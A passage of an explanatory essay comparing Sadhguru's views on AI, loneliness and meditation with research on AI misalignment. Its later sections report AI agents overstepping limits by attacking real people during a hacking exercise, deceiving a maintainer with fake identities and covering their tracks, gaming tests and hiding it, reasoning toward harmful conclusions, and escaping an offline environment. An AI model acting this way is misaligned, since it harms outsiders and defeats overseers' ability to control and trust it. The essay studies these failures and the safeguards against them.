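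He is also relaxed about who gains power. In Entrepreneur Middle East's *The Architect of Enduring Change*, he predicts that business leaders will become the most significant leaders on the planet within 30 to 50 years, and that they will care less about personal wealth. Kulveit and colleagues rely less on executives' character, because they argue that competition pushes aside those who resist it.

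The two fears do overlap. Kulveit and colleagues describe a future in which people have little real influence but plenty of AI companions, entertaining virtual worlds and drugs for pleasant states of mind, which is close to Sadhguru's picture of medicated idleness. A distracted population would also be less likely to defend its rights while it still could. This may be the best argument for his remedy, but it holds only if people use their clearer minds to act politically before they lose their leverage.

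Kulveit and colleagues may be wrong about the future. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises two such scenarios and points out that they assume AI progress will continue uninterrupted while people gradually lose power. Mass unemployment could well provoke bans or strikes early in the process. If it did not, the prospects would be poor, since Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping this loss of power.

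### Loneliness and mental illness

Sadhguru's fear about loneliness is less closely tied to AI. He discussed it with Vivek Murthy, then the US Surgeon General, at Harvard Medical School on 28 September 2024. Murthy said that well over half of young people report loneliness, and that social disconnection is associated with a 29% higher risk of heart disease and a 50% higher risk of dementia. In *The Silent Epidemic of Our Time* (2024), the Isha Foundation's edited excerpt of the conversation, Sadhguru answers that loneliness is psychological rather than social, since people can feel lonely in a crowd or when others love them. He warns that in 10 to 15 years every family may have at least one "mentally broken" member.

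The foundation's excerpt does not connect this forecast to AI. But South Asian Herald's *Loneliness is an incubation period for mental illness, says Sadhguru Jaggi Vasudev* reports the same event and paraphrases him as saying that it could happen as AI advances if nothing is in place to deal with AI's impact. In the Entrepreneur interview, he also blames degraded soil, which he says harms mental health through food. There he credits the forecast about families to "many responsible scientists", without naming any, and gives a timeframe of 15 to 20 years.

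He also mentions predictions that 30–33% of people will be mentally ill by 2050. Even if a third of people were ill and illness were distributed randomly, about 20% of four-person families and 2% of ten-person extended families would have no ill member. Both shares would probably be higher, since mental illness tends to run in families. Whether the two forecasts agree therefore depends on what he means by a family.

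AI might ease loneliness or make it worse. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), by researchers at OpenAI and MIT, cites earlier work in which chatbots made people less lonely, at least for a while. It also cites studies of Replika, a companion chatbot, whose users sometimes came to believe it had needs and emotions they must look after, which harmed their mental health. The researchers say heavy use alone cannot explain how people fare, because the user and the chatbot influence each other. Sadhguru's explanation covers only the user, but a chatbot that acts hurt when an already lonely person tries to log off makes things worse.

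He took part in a panel on AI and mental health at another Harvard event, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center's *Consciousness* conference, on 11 October 2025. The programme lists him alongside specialists such as John Torous, who directs the hospital's digital psychiatry division and had spoken on the same subject that morning. According to VoiceRank, they discussed whether AI can replace human beings and whether a mental health crisis is imminent. The Sadhguru Center for a Conscious Planet hosted the conference, so his presence does not mean that psychiatrists had independently endorsed his forecast.

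### Seven minutes a day

His practical answer is Miracle of Mind, a free app released in February 2025 that offers a seven-minute guided meditation. Its AI features include "Ask Sadhguru", which answers users' questions from his teachings. In July 2025, he told Mastakar that he wanted three billion people, about half of all adults, to meditate for seven minutes a day within 18 to 24 months. He said in The National (2025) that the world would be better for everyone if three billion people were a little calmer and saner.

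The app had a million downloads in 15 hours, which the Entrepreneur article describes as quicker than ChatGPT, but few people seem to have kept using it. In mid-May 2026, AppGoblin's *Miracle of Mind* page estimated 2.8 million installations and about 131,000 monthly users on Android, and 1.1 million installations and about 67,000 monthly users on iPhones. That is roughly 198,000 monthly users in total, or one for every 15,000 people in the target. The estimates may be well off, and people can meditate without opening an app. The foundation is also still expanding it, with a Nepali version announced for June 2026 in B360's *Miracle of Mind, free meditation app by Sadhguru, to be launched* (2026). But even if the true number of users were 100 times higher, it would be less than 1% of the goal, and his deadline runs out between January and July 2027.

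A small daily practice could still help the people who keep it up. The Isha studies of stress and mood are encouraging, but they mostly concern longer practices. Sadhguru told Mastakar that "a lot of studies" show that seven minutes is enough to steady a person's mood, but he did not name them. Feeling calmer also may not give someone who has lost a job a reason to get up in the morning. Sadhguru accepts part of this. He calls the app a way to learn "in small measure" and says that deeper change takes far more time and effort.

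The app also rewards users for meditating regularly and tracks their streaks, or consecutive days of meditation. Streaks work because people hate to break them, which is a mild compulsion. That may be a good way to start a healthy habit, but it uses the app's design to change people's behavior, and a company can use the same technique to keep them talking to a chatbot.

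## Can the machine itself be the danger?

Sadhguru's fears about misuse and dependence both begin with people who cannot stop themselves. Many AI researchers also worry about misalignment, in which an AI system behaves in ways that neither its developers nor its users intended. The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a British government organisation that tests advanced models. Its paper *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) defines alignment as whether a model reliably acts as intended and respects the limits people have given it. If alignment can fail badly, people could come to harm even in a world where everyone was conscious.

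### How harm can happen without a culprit

The researchers' argument starts with how companies make these systems. Programmers write ordinary software line by line, so they can usually find the line that caused a fault. Developers instead train a large AI model, partly by letting it attempt tasks and reinforcing whatever earns a high score. The score only approximates what they want. If automatic tests grade a programming task, a model can earn full marks by fixing the program or by tampering with the tests, and training reinforces the tampering too unless someone notices it.

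An AI agent also chooses its own steps. A person gives it a goal, and it may then take hundreds of actions that nobody reviews. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test in which an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte item that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. A real user giving the same harmless instruction would have wanted only to free up space.

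Developers look for bad shortcuts and train against them. But they can correct only what they notice, and a model scores better if its cheating goes unnoticed. Learning to cheat may also lead to worse behavior. Faisal reports research that Anthropic published in August 2026, in which models that had learned to cheat during training developed more serious misalignment.

None of this requires subjective experience. A chess program can give up a rook to trap a king without wanting anything, because it only has to compare moves and pick one that is likely to win. Likewise, an agent only has to pick actions that tend to complete its task, and these occasionally include deceiving someone. Sadhguru already expects machines to act on data as well as analyse it, and that ability is enough for this argument to apply.

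Swami Sarvapriyananda, another Hindu teacher, agrees with Sadhguru that AI is not conscious, but he does not conclude that people should treat it as a mere device. He leads the Vedanta Society of New York and has talked with Anthropic's researchers about consciousness. *Monk Explores AI's Potential, Warns Of Its Deeper Implications* (Mohan, 2026) quotes the phrase "AI is intelligent but not conscious" in an account of one of his talks. *AI could be humanity’s 4th great ego shock* (IANS, 2026) reports him saying in October that "AI should be treated as a person". He also mentioned "persona drift", in which a model's responses and reasoning shift as it takes on a role.

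Sadhguru's audiences often ask him about consciousness instead. In a conversation with technology leaders in Silicon Valley, he took questions on whether AI can become conscious and whether consciousness comes from information processing. These questions take up about 17 minutes in the published outline. The outline also mentions policy, but none of its headings is about AI that oversteps its instructions.

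### Is a machine "clear cut"?

Sadhguru said on the Isha Foundation's blog that people can forge information "but a machine is clear cut." He was talking about jobs, not safety, but his case against blaming technology depends on something like this being true. If a machine just does what people tell it, the danger lies with the people.

In July 2026, UK AISI set seven AI models an exercise in hacking into a simulated network. Its *Incident Report* says that in 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions on the live internet against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst case, it tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project, whose code is public and open to proposed changes. It created fake identities and used them to pressure the project's maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the change,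 it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. A human maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

Nobody had instructed the model to deceive anyone, and AISI concluded that the deception was a by-product of pursuing the task. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 overstepped in nine of its 43 runs. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) quotes Anthropic calling the behaviour, which included forging information, "a severe form of dishonesty".

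The model might have mistaken real people for characters in the exercise, since it described them as "personas". Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested that explanation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. On long tasks, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real outsider. They then let the model continue in a simulation with no internet access.

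After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked, that an attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. But when it resumed the task, it kept attacking in every sample, even after 16 additions. The researchers then added a section that said DO NOT ATTACK, and it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

The model also often inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although human programmers use such assistants all the time. Every clearly invalid argument that Järviniemi and colleagues found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would make the attack acceptable. They call this "motivated reasoning", though they had little information about the model's training and relied heavily on what it wrote about its own reasons.

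Sadhguru describes something similar in people when he says that the intellect defends whatever a person identifies with. A system that calls an act harmful and then carries on also looks much like what he calls compulsiveness. He could accept that comparison and keep his diagnosis, but it would then apply to machines as well as their users, and his cure could help only the users because he says a robot cannot meditate.

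Järviniemi and colleagues put eight models through the same 100 simulated scenarios and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 tried most often, but it was not the only one to do so.

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason given for stopping short |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
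| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5's attack rate was zero, but the model might have attacked if attacking had been easier. The newer Claude models had low rates, but they may have behaved well because they detected the test. Their output raised the possibility of an alignment test much more often than that of Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs. GPT-6 Astra's result may instead overstate the danger. In 89% of runs, its output described the results it was getting as fabricated, and it might act differently on the real internet.

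The AI safety company Gray Swan looked at more ordinary work. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports how often agents cheated to complete tasks in 25 scenarios, for 20 models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%, according to Faisal. Both models were given the same tasks, so differences in users' greed or self-control cannot explain the gap.

Scenarios designed to catch cheating probably offer more openings for it than everyday work does, so the rates in everyday work may be lower. The estimates are also imprecise. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with a plausible range of 1.2% to 7.8%. But that range is too narrow to explain a gap of 62 percentage points. A good score on one test also doesn't guarantee a good score on another. Claude Opus 5 hardly ever delivered an attack in AISI's simulations but cheated in 14.1% of Gray Swan's runs.

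*Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models in an AISI study cheated on hacking tasks, and that most of them did not admit it when asked.

### Would careful builders be enough?

Sadhguru could answer that people built these machines, often in a hurry, and set up the tests. Much in AISI's own account supports this. Its staff had left internet access on and switched off the developers' safety filters. In some runs, the instructions wrongly ruled out the intended solution. Nobody had built a way to monitor the agents as they worked, and AISI admits that it was too slow to reconsider internet access as models improved.

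Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four more cases in which Claude models entered real systems without authorisation. In all four, Claude had been told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it. Even the Gray Swan results can be interpreted in line with Sadhguru's view, since some companies may have trained their models more carefully than others.

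But as with the microphone, who is to blame is a separate question from how to prevent harm. AISI says the faulty instructions do not fully explain what happened, because in some runs the agent overstepped even though it had what it needed to solve the task properly. Leaving the internet on cannot be the whole explanation either, since Faisal reports that in July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from an offline test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

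Careful AI developers also need to know which dangers to guard against. A kind and attentive surgeon in 1840 still infected patients because surgeons did not yet understand how infection spread. AI developers are partly in the same position. UK AISI describes tests for misalignment as "still nascent", since it is harder to find out whether a model will misbehave than whether it is capable of misbehaving.

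A company can miss incidents even when it searches hard for them. Anthropic found three of its four incidents in a first search of about 141,000 records of its models' work. It found the fourth, from January 2026, only in August, in records that the first search had missed. Newer models also don't always behave better. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that OpenAI's new model attacked outsiders more often than two of its predecessors. This difference is hard to attribute to OpenAI's staff becoming less conscious.

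A careful developer might withhold a model until alignment methods improve. That would be a strong answer to the problem, but Sadhguru says holding the technology back is the wrong approach.

Better evidence on whether AI systems are only devices would come from ordinary work, where there is no test for models to detect. Independent auditors could examine records of agents that had clear instructions from competent people, and count how often the agents went beyond what they were allowed to do. Sadhguru would be largely right if nearly every harmful action came from a bad instruction or a faulty set-up. But if the rate of overstepping depended mainly on which model was used, training users would not be enough.

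The question about builders needs a different test. A developer could predict, before training a model, how often it would overstep its limits, then let outsiders check the prediction. A developer whose predictions were right several times in a row would have the kind of control people expect to have over a device.

### Restrain the technology or train its users?

In his July 2025 interview with Mastakar, Sadhguru said, "Let technology grow unbridled." He said people need "not to tame the technology but to train the hands that use it". Part of his reason was gratitude that technology lets him speak to the whole world, whereas only fifty or a hundred people could hear Krishna, Buddha or Jesus when they spoke.

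That is a good reason to want the technology, but the technology may still need limits. The internet that carries his talks also carried deepfakes of him, which he asked a court to restrain.

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) comes close to testing the idea of training the hands. The study ran 22 models on 23 hacking tasks each, under three sets of instructions. The strictest set listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. Stronger instructions from the user cut the cheating rate by about three-quarters, from 33.0% to 8.5%.

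This evidence supports Sadhguru, but it has limits. Even under the strictest instructions, eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and a warning made four models cheat more often. Some of the cheating also shifted from searching the web for answers to probing the test's infrastructure. So even a user who writes excellent instructions has to choose the right model and check its work.

Restraint can be fairly mild. Within an hour of its security alert, AISI had stopped all the runs and isolated the machines involved. It now wants staff to justify internet access each time, and it is adding monitoring that can block an agent's actions as they happen. These limits let useful work continue.

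Alert people also helped. The maintainer refused the malicious code, and a member of the public became suspicious and opened it in a secure, isolated environment. Sadhguru would be right to credit them, but UK AISI warns that the margin was narrow in several cases and that human vigilance would not reliably stop a more capable agent.

A law against releasing certain models, or a pause in building new ones, would go much further. Either could give researchers time to improve alignment methods, but it would also delay the benefits of better AI and could give an advantage to anyone who ignored it. AISI could stop quickly because it controlled its own machines. A wider pause would need either an agreement that rivals could verify or governments willing to enforce the pause, because nobody controls all the world's AI developers.

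Not every Hindu teacher shares Sadhguru's dislike of restraint. IANS's *‘AI only invention going to change things within us’* (2026) reports on an October talk by Brahmavihari Swami, a monk of the Hindu organisation BAPS. He said AI differs from fire, the wheel and the light bulb because it will change people from within. He also worried about AI agents, saying, "Till now, washing machines did not reproduce smaller washing machines."

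The joke is an exaggeration, since agents still run on computers that people own and pay for. But agents can already build on one another's work without anyone arranging it. During the AISI exercise, one agent left public instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Sadhguru's comparison works poorly for agents because a laptop does not do this.

Brahmavihari Swami wants human oversight and safeguards. He said people should face AI with faith, but that this does not rule out "the red lights that control it". His position seems more sensible than Sadhguru's, because people who use AI calmly still benefit from safeguards.

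An experiment could measure how much training users and restraining machines each reduce harm. Researchers could give the same model to many teams and randomly assign some to thorough training in careful use, some to technical limits, some to both and some to neither. Sadhguru could design part of the training, including meditation. If the trained teams had as few harmful incidents as the teams with technical limits, he would have a much better case for leaving technology unbridled.

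No experiment of that kind could settle the argument over a pause, where much depends on how alignment research makes progress. A year without new models could make later ones considerably safer if researchers can learn most of what they need from existing models, but it would achieve much less if the important problems appear only in more capable ones.
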